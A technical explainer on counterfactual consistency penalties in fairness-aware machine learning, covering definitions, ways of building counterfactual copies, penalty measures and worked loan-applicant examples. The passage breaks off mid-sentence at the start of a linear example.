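# Counterfactual consistency penalties: how they are built and weighted, and what they do to accuracy and fairness

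## What counterfactual consistency asks of a model

A counterfactual consistency penalty is a term in a machine-learning model's training loss, the number that training minimizes. The penalty grows when the model gives different answers about a person and a copy of that person edited to change their race, sex, age or a similar characteristic. A characteristic that should not by itself change a person's outcome is called a sensitive attribute. Researchers have tried such penalties on credit, medical and criminal-justice data, and on classifiers that flag abusive comments.

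A 24-year-old applies for a loan, and the bank's model gives her a 40% chance of repaying. The bank requires at least 50%, so it turns her down. An analyst then changes her age group from "under 25" to "25 and over", adjusts whatever else in her file would have been different had she been older, and runs the model again. The new estimate is 60%, enough for the loan. Her file and its edited copy are a counterfactual pair, and the rule the analyst used to make the copy is a counterfactual edit. During training, a consistency penalty pushes the two estimates in pairs like this one closer together.

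### What age changes in the file

If an applicant had been in a different age group, any features that age affects could have been different too. A causal diagram for loan repayment might have arrows from age group to employment tenure and credit history, because a 24-year-old has had little time to build either, and from both of these to repayment. Tenure and credit history are mediators, meaning that the sensitive attribute influences them and they influence the outcome. Another arrow runs from age group to housing status, since younger people more often rent. A proxy is a feature from which a model can guess the sensitive attribute but which it is not supposed to use in its place. Housing status is a proxy if the bank has decided that renting must not stand in for youth. No arrow runs from age group to the amount or duration of the loan, so the edit does not change them.

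This sorting follows a worked example in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), but it is less firm than it looks. In the example, employment tenure is a mediator and the number of dependents is a proxy. When the same paper ranks the features of a real German credit dataset by their statistical tie to age, it places employment among the proxies and dependents among the features unaffected by age. Statistics alone cannot determine whether a feature is a proxy, because that depends partly on a judgement about its use. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines a proxy as a feature downstream of the sensitive attribute that people choose to label as one. It calls a downstream feature whose influence people accept a "resolving variable", such as the choice of department in a university's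 admissions. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), a survey of the competing definitions, concludes that no single clear one exists.

### Kusner's definition and its three steps

The formal demand comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Counterfactual fairness requires that a prediction be the same in the actual world and in one where the person belonged to another group. Write A for the sensitive attribute, Ŷ for the prediction and U for the person's background, meaning the causes of the features that the file does not record. Let Ŷ(s) be the prediction the model would make if A were set to s and U stayed the same. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a, every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

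$$\Pr\big[\hat{Y}(a)=y \,\big|\, x,\,a\big]=\Pr\big[\hat{Y}(a')=y \,\big|\, x,\,a\big].$$

Both sides describe the same person, with the same recorded facts to the right of the bar, and differ only in the value A is set to.

Computing the right-hand side takes three steps. Suppose the bank believes that tenure in years equals 1 + 4 × (age group) + U, where age group is 0 for under 25 and 1 for 25 and over, and the applicant has two years of tenure. The first step, abduction, infers her background, U. Since 2 = 1 + 0 + U, U is 1, meaning she has a year more tenure than her age group alone would give her. The second step, action, sets age group to 1 and keeps U at 1. The third, prediction, recomputes whatever depends on age group, so tenure becomes 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 years. Often the file does not determine U exactly, so abduction yields a probability for each possible background, which is why the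 definition compares probabilities.

The model has to score a 24-year-old with two years of tenure the same as the older counterfactual copy with six, so tenure can affect the score only to the extent that it departs from what age explains. Neither removing age from the inputs nor blindness, which replaces the sensitive attribute with the same neutral placeholder for everybody, achieves this, because tenure still carries information about age. In Kusner and colleagues' car insurance example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that prices on car colour alone overcharges them. If the relationships are linear, an insurer that uses both colour and race can subtract the part of the colour preference that race explains, which makes its prices counterfactually fair. Kusner and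 colleagues prove that a model is guaranteed to be counterfactually fair if it predicts only from things that the sensitive attribute does not influence, including inferred background variables.

The definition's weakness is that it depends on the causal model. Kusner and colleagues concede that data, even from experiments, cannot in general confirm equations like the one for tenure, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. The diagram is uncertain too. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of possible diagrams for ten variables at about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. In the paper's small example, a tax authority's model scores a local man whose income is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. His immigrant counterpart has an income of 0.7, but a different equation would give a different income. A lender's model can therefore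 pass the test under the lender's diagram but fail it under one drawn by a critic.

In text, the edit is often a swap of words, with almost no causal model involved. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found that a toxic-comment classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Those two sentences should get the same score, but "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" arguably should not, since only the first is a common insult. Garg and colleagues call such cases asymmetric. The two sentences deserve different predictions, and a penalty that forces those predictions together does harm.

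### Two demands that sound similar

*Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) lists more than twenty notions of fairness that researchers had proposed within a few years. Counterfactual fairness is easy to confuse with similar notions.

A related principle is that similar people should get similar predictions. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) assumes a task-specific distance d(x, y) between any two people, open to public argument, and requires that the outcome probabilities for x and y differ by no more than d(x, y). Both x and y are real people. The 24-year-old might be compared with a 40-year-old of similar creditworthiness, and the result depends on who defines "similar". Kilbertus and colleagues liken this to matching, in which a researcher who cannot observe the counterfactual uses a real person with close values on the other features. Counterfactual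 consistency compares a person with an altered copy, so it needs a rule for making the copy but no distance between people.

The other related criterion is equality of rates between groups. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of younger and older applicants. Equalised odds, from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay, and among people who would default. Neither measures how the decision for any one applicant would change under an edit. Hardt and colleagues note that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, provided the percentages match. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an admissions example, in which a university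 meets the target by admitting only the women who faced the fewest barriers.

A model that predicts every default correctly satisfies equalised odds, but it violates demographic parity whenever the groups default at different rates. It also violates counterfactual fairness if group membership is among the causes of default, for instance because prejudiced employers refuse to hire some applicants, who then cannot repay their loans. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) shows that, in general, neither counterfactual fairness nor demographic parity implies the other.

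### Six applicants and six measures

A classifier computes a raw score, the logit z, and converts it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so the bank approves when the logit is 0 or above. The table has six invented applicants, and the 24-year-old is number 1. The edit moves each applicant to the other age group.

| Applicant | Age group | Repaid? | Logit: recorded → edited | Probability: recorded → edited | Decision: recorded → edited |
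|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 25 | yes | −0.4 → 0.4 | 0.40 → 0.60 | decline → approve |
| 2 | under 25 | yes | 1.0 → 1.5 | 0.73 → 0.82 | approve → approve |
| 3 | under 25 | no | −1.0 → −0.5 | 0.27 → 0.38 | decline → decline |
| 4 | 25 and over | yes | 2.0 → 1.5 | 0.88 → 0.82 | approve → approve |
| 5 | 25 and over | yes | 1.0 → 0.5 | 0.73 → 0.62 | approve → approve |
| 6 | 25 and over | no | 0.4 → −0.4 | 0.60 → 0.40 | approve → decline |

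Accuracy is the share of correct decisions on the recorded files. The bank wrongly declines applicant 1 and wrongly approves applicant 6, so accuracy is 4/6, or 67%. Log-loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true label. Applicant 1 repaid, and the model had given repayment a probability of 0.40, so her log-loss is −ln 0.40, about 0.92. The average over all six applicants is 0.482. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, while log-loss also depends on how confident the model was, and confident mistakes raise it sharply.

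The counterfactual gap is the average absolute difference between the two predictions in a pair. On logits, the six differences are 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.60. On probabilities, the average is 0.13. Wasif and colleagues report the gap on logits and Garg and colleagues report it on probabilities, so their figures are not directly comparable. Both use absolute differences. In this table, signed logit differences would cancel to zero because the edit raises the three younger applicants' logits by exactly as much as it lowers the older ones'.

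The flip rate is the share of people whose decision changes under the edit. Here the decision changes for applicants 1 and 6, so the flip rate is 33%. Valério and colleagues split flips by direction. One of the two applicants the bank declined would have got the loan (50%), and one of the four it approved would have lost it (25%). The flip rate doesn't always rise with the gap, because even a large shift changes no decision if it happens far from the threshold, while a tiny shift next to the threshold can change one.

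The demographic parity gap is the difference in approval rates between younger and older applicants on the recorded files. The bank approved one of three younger applicants and all three older ones, a gap of 0.67. The equalised odds gap also uses the repayment column. Among those who repaid, the bank approved one of two younger applicants and both older ones, so the true positive rates differ by 0.5. Among those who defaulted, it declined the one younger applicant and approved the one older applicant, so the false positive rates differ by 1.

 

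Software packages vary in how they combine the two differences. The equalised odds function in Fairlearn, a Python library, returns the larger one, which here is 1. The corresponding function in AIF360, another library, returns their signed average, younger minus older, which is −0.75.

Neither group measure uses the edited halves of the columns, and the counterfactual gap and flip rate do not use the repayment column. A penalty computed from pairs therefore does not directly constrain the group gaps, so Wasif and colleagues advise lenders and other users to audit group outcomes separately.

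### The penalised objective

Training with a consistency penalty minimises the task loss plus λ times the disagreement within pairs. With log-loss as the task loss ℓ, and with disagreement measured on logits as Garg and colleagues do in training, this is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|g(x_i)-g(x_i')\big|,$$

where x′ᵢ is the edited copy of person i, g gives the logit and f the probability. The weight λ is a number that the developer picks. At λ = 0 the formula is ordinary training.

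On the six applicants, the bank's model has a log-loss of 0.482 and a disagreement of 0.60, so its penalized loss is 0.482 + 0.60λ. A model that ignores the files and gives everyone the same 67% chance of repaying, the share who actually repaid, has a higher log-loss of 0.637, but its disagreement is zero for any edit. Once λ exceeds about 0.26, this second model has the lower penalized loss, even though it has learned nothing about individual applicants. Accuracy would not reveal the drop in predictive quality, because the second model approves all six applicants and is right about four of them, the same number as the bank's model. In practice, training can settle on many models between these two, and the weight λ affects which one by setting how much predictive quality the developer will give up for each unit of agreement.

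## Which features are edited, masked or held fixed

The penalized objective uses an edited copy x′ of each person but doesn't specify how to make it. The choice of edit determines what the model has to ignore. Applicant 1, for example, is 24 and has two years of employment tenure. If the edit changes only her age group, a model can satisfy the penalty and still rely heavily on tenure. If the edit also raises her tenure to the six years she might have had when older, the model mostly can't do both.

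### Blindness and flipping the attribute alone

Blindness replaces the sensitive attribute with the same placeholder for everyone, so two records that differ only in that attribute become identical. In text, Garg and colleagues replace every word on a list of identity terms with one special token. The token shows that a comment mentions a group, but not which one. This guarantees the same prediction when one listed word is swapped for another, but it guarantees little else. "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" still differ after masking, and a classifier can discriminate through associated words such as "church" and "temple".

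For tabular data, *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) notes that leaving the sensitive attribute out of the inputs removes its direct effect on the prediction. Its indirect effect through other features, such as tenure, remains.

Flipping the attribute alone means changing only the age-group column. The difference between the two predictions then measures only the direct effect of age. Many lenders' models do not take age as an input, so the flip changes nothing and the penalty is zero, however much they use renting as a sign of youth.

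Flipping only the protected attribute can also produce combinations of features that few real people have. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, give the example of race and zip code, which are correlated because of segregation, so changing race but not zip code can produce a combination that is rare in the population. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, give the example of a man whose sex alone is changed, which produces a woman who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg. A penalty computed on such copies constrains the model's predictions for kinds of people it will rarely encounter.

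### Swapping identity words

For text, Garg and colleagues swap identity words. For a pair such as "gay" and "straight", they replace every occurrence of each word with the other. A comment with no listed word has no copy and adds nothing to the penalty. They train on 35 of their 50 listed terms and hold back 12 single words and three two-word phrases to test whether agreement extends to groups the penalty never covered. During training, they make one copy per comment, replacing each identity word with another at random. The rule doesn't account for what else a writer would have changed, so "Christians go to church" can become "Jews go to church".

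Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, discard swaps that do not fit the sentence. A post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries is still hate speech if "Hispanics" replaces "Mexicans", but they argue that it is not if "women" does. Their filter keeps a swapped sentence only if GPT-2, a language model, assigns it at least as high a probability as the original.

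The filter was tested on posts from the social network Gab, with the paper's own authors as annotators. In 500 posts where GPT-2 rated the original group word most likely, annotators who saw a blank and four options picked the original 75% of the time (chance is 25%). When they chose the better of two swaps, they agreed with the filter 63% of the time (chance is 50%). The filter therefore seems better at recognizing stereotyped posts than at choosing good replacements.

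### Pairs that deserve different predictions

"That's so gay" and "That's so straight" form an asymmetric pair. Suppose a good classifier gives the first a 90% chance of being toxic and the second 10%. The logits are about 2.2 and −2.2, so the pair adds 4.4 to the total disagreement, and training can reduce it only by making at least one of the two predictions worse. If both logits move to 0, both sentences get 50%. Lowering the first score lets through an insult to gay people. No comparable insult targets straight people, so they lose nothing from the same error. Equal treatment of the two sentences can therefore hurt the more vulnerable group. Blindness makes the error unavoidable because it turns both sentences into the same string.

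Garg and colleagues apply the penalty only to comments that human raters labelled non-toxic. They reason that stereotyping attacks mostly occur in toxic comments, and that most swaps in a harmless comment leave it harmless. But "That's so straight" is non-toxic, so the penalty still applies to it, and a random swap can turn it into "That's so gay". The likelihood filter has the same problem. If GPT-2 assigns a higher likelihood to the "gay" version, the filter rejects the swap from "gay" to "straight" but accepts the reverse.

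Even so, the choice of pairs measurably affects the results. On the Gab posts, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues report F1 scores for hate speech, which balance missed cases against false alarms. The classifier scored 73.3 with their filter, 70.0 with the rule that uses every swap of a non-hateful post, and 73.3 without any penalty. Their fairness test is harder to interpret because it counts a smaller counterfactual gap as better even on stereotyped sentences, where they argue that predictions may rightly differ.

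### Carrying the change through to mediators

The remaining four methods also change the features that the attribute influences, and they can give different results for the same person. As an example, we assign tenures of 2, 1 and 0 years to applicants 1 to 3 from the earlier table, who are under 25, and 8, 4 and 3 years to applicants 4 to 6, who are older. The averages are 1 and 5 years, which fits the earlier equation for tenure.

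Kusner and colleagues' three steps change applicant 1's two years to six, if the causal model's diagram and equations are right. Wrong equations can produce people who could not exist. De Lara and colleagues applied a linear causal model to data on US law students. In that model, changing a student's race from Black to white adds one fixed amount to the exam score and another to the grade average. Some of the resulting copies had grade averages above the maximum of 4.0.

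A trained generator replaces the equations with a neural network. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, build one in these steps:

1. The generator takes an applicant's file and produces two versions of her mediators, one for each age group.
2. The training procedure replaces the version for her actual group with her real values.
3. A second network, the discriminator, receives both versions and estimates which one is real.
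4. The generator adjusts to make the discriminator fail, while an extra loss term keeps its version for her actual group close to her real values.
5. The developer then uses the version for the other group as the edited copy.

The developer still has to know which features age influences. The method also assumes that the recorded features capture every common cause of group and mediators, and that people with any given values of the features age does not influence include members of both groups. For a single numerical mediator that rises or falls steadily with one background cause, Ma and colleagues prove that the generator can either keep the applicant's rank within her group or reverse it. Applicant 1 has the longest tenure of the three younger applicants, so the generator gives her either eight years, the longest tenure among the older applicants, or three, the shortest.

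Optimal transport needs no causal diagram. A transport map gives each younger applicant new feature values so that the edited younger group has the same distribution as the real older group. Many maps do this, and the optimal one minimizes the average squared distance between people and their edited copies. With one feature, it keeps everyone's rank, so applicant 1 gets eight years. With several features, it maps them jointly. De Lara and colleagues estimated a map from the heights and weights of 247 men and 260 women. It turned "Bob", who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, into a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg.

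This approach assumes that the closest overall matching between groups gives each person the right counterpart. De Lara and colleagues prove that these counterparts match those from the causal model when all relationships are linear with additive background terms and no hidden cause affects both the attribute and the features. They also give an example where the counterparts don't match, in which the attribute determines how strongly one feature affects another.

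De Lara and colleagues prove that any classifier with demographic parity passes the counterfactual test under some map that pairs the groups. A company could train its model first and then look for a map under which it passes, so the researchers argue that developers must be able to justify the map they use.

Nearest-neighbour matching uses real people as copies. Popoola and Sheppard first list the features that a lender may legitimately consider, such as income, credit score and length of employment. They split the training data by group and recorded outcome, put the listed features on a common scale, and find the closest person in the other group who had the same outcome. They can discard matches that are too far apart. If tenure is the only listed feature, applicant 6 is closest to applicant 1 but defaulted. Applicant 1 repaid, so her match is applicant 5, who has four years of tenure.

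Matching selects a person whose current tenure is close to the applicant's, while the other three methods estimate the tenure she would have had. Popoola and Sheppard do not claim that a match is what the applicant would have been. Their method assumes that the list is right and that the outcomes mean the same in both groups, although they concede that lenders observe repayment only for applicants who were approved.

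The table shows how much the choice matters for a model that adds 0.2 to the logit for each year of tenure and ignores age itself.

| Edit | Main assumption | Applicant 1's tenure in the copy | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip age group alone | Nothing else would have differed | 2 years | 0 |
| Causal model | The diagram and equations are right | 6 years | 0.8 |
| Trained generator | No hidden common causes; tenure moves steadily with one background cause | 8 or 3 years | 1.2 or 0.2 |
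| Optimal transport | The nearest arrangement of the groups finds the right counterpart | 8 years | 1.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | The listed features and outcomes make people comparable | 4 years | 0.4 |

### Three roles for a feature

A developer also has to decide which features the edit may change. Wasif and colleagues give each feature one of the three roles from the loan example: a fixed feature, such as the loan amount; a mediator that is allowed to carry age's influence, such as tenure; or a proxy that is not allowed to, such as housing status. Their generator edits the permitted mediators and copies everything else unchanged.

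Both members of a pair have the same housing status, so in a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, housing cancels out of the difference. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage the model from using housing as a proxy. To discourage this, Wasif and colleagues use a second network, trained to recover the age group from what the model has encoded. Training rewards the model when this network fails.

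To propose a role for each feature, Wasif and colleagues test how strongly it depends on the sensitive attribute once the other features are known. They rank the features by the result, treat the top 60% as influenced by the attribute, and label the top half of those as proxies. Because these shares are fixed, the method would label some features as mediators and proxies even in a dataset where age influenced nothing. Wasif and colleagues therefore want a named board to review the list, write down its reasons and hear appeals. The list needs checking because, in one of their own examples, the generator edits employment tenure and housing, which their ranking of the German credit data had labelled as proxies.

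### Why penalize a permitted route?

If the bank has decided that age may affect its decision through tenure, it seems odd for training to penalize a prediction for changing when tenure changes. Path-specific fairness criteria allow that change. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) starts from graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. The paper treats that route from sex to rejection as fair. Its criterion requires a decision to stay the same when the sensitive attribute is changed only along the unfair routes.

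*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes how to compute such a copy in two passes through the causal diagram. The first pass computes every feature with the applicant's actual age group. The second changes the age group but passes the change only along the forbidden routes, so every other route keeps its value from the first pass. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) presents the same idea as a diagram in which only some arrows carry the changed attribute. If the housing route is forbidden and the tenure route is permitted, applicant 1's copy might own a home but would still have two years of tenure. A penalty on this pair discourages the use of housing but not tenure, whereas a penalty based on Wasif and colleagues' edit discourages the use of tenure but not housing.

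They answer that the penalty has a different purpose. They want to prevent "brittle decision flips" without removing everything that mediators contribute, and they keep the edits small and realistic. In their experiments, they multiply the generator's change by 0.20 to 0.25, so a full edit of four years would shrink to about ten months to a year.

This answer does not work for a linear model. With a weight of 0.2 per year of tenure, the full edit changes the logit by 0.8 and an edit one-fifth the size changes it by 0.16. Training still pushes the weight on tenure towards zero, exactly as it would with the full edit and a λ one-fifth as large. The answer works better for a model whose approval probability jumps at a threshold. If the jump is at two and a half years of tenure, a small edit moves applicant 1 across it and incurs a large penalty, while a model whose approval probability rises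 gradually over the same range incurs a small one. Preventing such jumps is a reasonable aim, since a few months of work should rarely decide a loan. But this is a kind of robustness, and a model could achieve it while still penalizing young applicants through housing.

Path-specific methods can also handle a feature that carries both fair and unfair influence, which is impossible when each feature has a single role. Suppose being young lowers an applicant's savings by $3,000 because she has had less time to save, and by another $2,000 because she pays higher rent, and the bank considers only the first effect fair. Chiappa and Gillam would add back the $2,000 and leave the rest of her savings unchanged, including whatever is particular to her. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) instead treats discrimination as an effect along forbidden causal paths and constrains that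 effect while fitting the model. Chiappa and Gillam object that this method has to average over every feature the forbidden paths reach, so the applicant's own savings are not used in her prediction. The constraint also applies to an average effect, which can be near zero when large individual effects in opposite directions cancel. Penalizing absolute differences prevents this cancellation.

### Can data identify the right copy?

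Nobody observes the same applicant in both groups, so the data may not show which copy is right. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026) state in the published version of *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* that without further assumptions no method can reliably achieve counterfactual fairness, even with infinite data. For example, one of the two possible generators keeps the younger applicants' ranks and the other reverses them, but both turn tenures of 2, 1 and 0 years into the same three values, 8, 4 and 3. Both reproduce the older group perfectly, so more applicants would not help to choose between them.

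Ma and colleagues reply by guarding against the worst case. In the 2023 version, they train ten generators and penalize the model using the one that produces the largest average squared difference in predictions. They add that the two answers are nearly the same when the mediator varies little among similar people. The guarantee covers only a single numerical mediator, and the ten training runs may not find both answers.

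The worst case on average may be mild for a particular person. If the score rises evenly with tenure, reversing the ranks gives the larger average squared difference, because applicant 3 goes from zero years to eight. Training would therefore use the reversed ranks, which give applicant 1's copy three years of tenure, and would not penalize her own worst case of eight years.

Another option is to bound path-specific effects when the data cannot determine them exactly, as Wu and colleagues do in work described in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022). A regulator could then ask whether a model is acceptable at the unfavourable end of the range. De Lara and colleagues avoid the problem by not requiring a causal model, but anyone using their map must then defend it as a sensible comparison rather than as a finding about what would have happened.

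### Can race be switched while all else stays fixed?

A deeper objection is that some attributes may have no correct counterfactual copy. Garg and colleagues cite Kohler-Hausmann (2019) for the concern that, because race is socially constructed, it may make no sense to modify it along with everything associated with it. On this view, changing only the race column does not change the person's race, but also changing neighbourhood, schooling and how others have treated the person describes somebody else.

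Garg and colleagues answer that they edit words, not people. Replacing "Asian" with "American" in a comment is well defined regardless of what race is. This answer works for comments that mention a group, but it does not help a lender, whose file describes the applicant herself. A well-defined swap can also change the rest of the meaning. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, citing Kasirzadeh and Smart's *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), criticize earlier methods for not checking whether a swap is small enough to preserve the label.

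With tabular data, a lender can compare applicants without claiming to have switched anyone's race. Nearest-neighbour matching compares two real applicants, and optimal transport compares people in corresponding positions in two groups. Both methods can be used even if race cannot be changed on its own. The penalty then requires similar scores for people the lender has judged comparable, so the lender has to defend that judgement rather than a claim about who an applicant would have been if their race were different.

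## How disagreement is measured and weighted

Once a lender has chosen an edit, the model makes two predictions for each applicant. The penalty is a single number measuring how far apart they are, multiplied by a weight λ. The effect of a given λ depends on how the difference is measured. In one simple linear model, a λ of 0.5 removes two-thirds of the disagreement if the penalty uses the squared difference between predictions, and all of it if the penalty uses the absolute difference.

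### Absolute and squared differences

Penalizing the difference between a pair's logits comes from image recognition. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) used it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* to defend classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often invisibly, to cause a mistake. The standard defence trains the classifier on altered images with their correct labels, but those labels do not show that an altered image is closer to its own original than to other images of the same class. Kannan and colleagues therefore added a term λL(g(x), g(x′)), where L grows with the difference between the two sets of logits. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) soon disputed the protection this gave. Garg and colleagues later applied the formula to fairness, replacing the altered image with a comment whose identity words had been swapped, and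 called the method counterfactual logit pairing.

Kannan and colleagues used a squared difference and mentioned the absolute difference as an alternative. Garg and colleagues chose the absolute difference. Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, square the difference in logits for yes-or-no outcomes and the difference in predictions for numerical ones, such as the cost of an insurance customer. For a pair whose logits differ by d, the two penalties are

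$$|d| \qquad\text{and}\qquad d^2, \qquad d = g(x)-g(x').$$

For the six loan applicants in the earlier table, the average absolute difference is 0.60 and the average squared difference is 0.38. Applicants 1 and 6, whose decisions flip, account for 44% of the absolute penalty but 56% of the squared one, because squaring gives large differences more influence.

The contrast between absolute and squared differences is sharper when the disagreement is uneven. Suppose one model shifts each of six applicants' logits by 0.6, while another shifts one applicant's by 3.6 and leaves the other five alone. The average absolute difference is 0.6 for both models, but the average squared difference is 0.36 for the first and 2.16 for the second. A developer who worries about a few people being treated very differently therefore has a reason to square the differences. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive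 Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) goes further by raising each difference to a power p, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 2/p. (The paper applies this to differences between people and their neighbours, but the arithmetic is the same for pairs.) With p = 2, the earlier six applicants again give 0.38. As p grows, the value approaches 0.64, the square of the largest difference, and the other four applicants stop affecting it.

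The absolute penalty has the advantage that it can make the two predictions agree exactly, while a squared penalty usually leaves a small difference. The slope of d² is 2d, so the squared penalty's push towards agreement weakens as the predictions converge, whereas the slope of |d| keeps a magnitude of 1 until they are equal.

### Logits or probabilities

A penalty on the difference in logits is the same for logits of 0 and 1 as for logits of 5 and 6, but a penalty on the difference in probabilities is much smaller for the second, more confident pair. Logits of 0 and 1 correspond to probabilities of 0.500 and 0.731, a difference of 0.231. Logits of 5 and 6 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.998, a difference of 0.004 before rounding.

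*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes the distance between predicted probabilities as a common measure of counterfactual fairness. *Towards Counterfactual Fairness-aware Domain Generalization in Changing Environments* (2023) also uses this distance in training, penalizing the norm of the difference between the probabilities under the two attribute values. The norm is not squared, so it acts like an absolute difference.

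The Jensen–Shannon divergence is another measure on probabilities. It compares each prediction with the midpoint of the two, m = (p + p′)/2:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,p')=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,m),$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)=p\ln\frac{p}{m}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-m}.$$

KL(p‖m) is the expected extra log-loss from predicting m when the true probability is p. The divergence is zero when the two predictions agree and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. For applicant 1, whose estimates are 0.40 and 0.60, it is 0.02. The divergence also applies to predictions over many categories, including a language model's choice of the next word. Developers of models that write free text can also build disagreement into a reward.

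| Measure | Logits 0 and 1 | Logits 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute or squared difference in logits | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute difference in probabilities | 0.231 | 0.004 |
| Squared difference in probabilities | 0.053 | 0.00002 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.029 | 0.0005 |

The appropriate scale depends on how the lender uses the prediction. If it approves everyone above 50%, the shift in logit from 5 to 6 changes no decision, but a penalty on logits still counts it. If it sets interest rates by the risk of default, the same shift cuts that risk from 0.67% to 0.25%, so one version of the applicant is charged for 2.7 times as much risk as the other. A logit difference of 1 always multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

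The scale also affects how strongly training corrects a bad pair. The toxicity classifier's scores of 98% for "Some people are gay" and 2% for "Some people are straight" correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9. An absolute penalty on logits gives each logit a gradient of the same size, however extreme the scores are. An absolute penalty on probabilities multiplies that gradient by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.02 at 0.98 or 0.02. The correction is therefore about thirteen times weaker for this pair than for a pair with both scores near 0.5, even though this pair's scores are much further apart. This is a good argument for training on logits even when results are easier to report as probabilities, as Garg and colleagues do.

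A model can reduce a penalty on logits by making all its logits smaller, even if it relies just as much on the sensitive attribute. As a control, Kannan and colleagues paired random images, mostly of different things. To their surprise, robustness still improved on two datasets of digits, and they suspected that the classifier was learning smaller logits. Penalizing the size of the logits directly, a method they call logit squeezing, worked better than random pairing on one of the two datasets.

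For the six applicants, halving every logit cuts the counterfactual gap on logits from 0.60 to 0.30. No decision changes, so accuracy stays at 67% and the flip rate at 33%. Log-loss rises from 0.482 to 0.555 because the model is less confident. With an absolute penalty, the model with halved logits has the lower penalized loss once λ exceeds about 0.24. A developer who looked only at the gap would conclude that the problem had halved, so the flip rate should be reported with the gap.

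### More than one edited copy

Switching an applicant between two age groups produces one counterfactual copy, while changing their age in years can produce dozens. The penalty can average over all the values of an attribute if there are only a few. For continuous attributes, Grari and colleagues draw values uniformly at random across the whole range. If they drew values in proportion to how often they occur in the population, training would seldom check the rare ones, and the model could remain unfair at those values.

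Averaging can still waste effort. A 75-year-old driver's predicted cost may barely change at 70 and change a great deal at 25. The strictest alternative penalizes the largest difference over all attribute values a′,

$$\max_{a'}\big(h(x)-h(x_{a'})\big)^2,$$

where h is the model's prediction and x_{a′} is the person's copy at the value a′. Grari and colleagues approximate this with a second network. It receives what the causal model has inferred about a person's background and outputs a distribution over attribute values. Training alternates between adjusting this network to make the expected squared difference larger and adjusting the predictor to make the penalized loss smaller. For one 75-year-old in a car insurance dataset, partway through training, the network was choosing mostly low ages, where the differences were largest, and hardly any near 75.

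The second network's gain over even sampling was clearest on a crime dataset whose sensitive attribute is an ethnic group's share of the local population. The average squared difference was 0.741 without a penalty, 0.015 with even sampling and 0.008 with the second network. Prediction error was about the same for both kinds of sampling (0.452 and 0.445, against 0.412 without a penalty). On simulated insurance data, where Grari and colleagues knew the true copies, the two methods were nearly tied at 0.201 and 0.200. All these figures are averages over 1,000 copies of each person, so they do not show how much the worst copy improved, which is the second network's intended purpose.

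A person can also have several counterfactual copies because her background is uncertain. Kher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, point out that counterfactual fairness requires the whole distribution of predictions to match, and a penalty on the difference between averages can miss a mismatch. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying for every background consistent with her file. For her older copy, it gives 40% for half of those backgrounds and 80% for the other half. Both averages are 60%, so a penalty on averages is zero. Kher and colleagues replace it with the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of a large family of functions of the predictions and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

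They direct this criticism at Grari and colleagues, among others, but it applies only to penalties that average the differences before squaring. The penalty in Grari and colleagues' paper squares each difference first. In the example, every background contributes a squared difference of 0.04, so the penalty is 0.04 rather than zero.

### A linear example

A case simple enough to solve exactly shows what λ does. Suppose the label is

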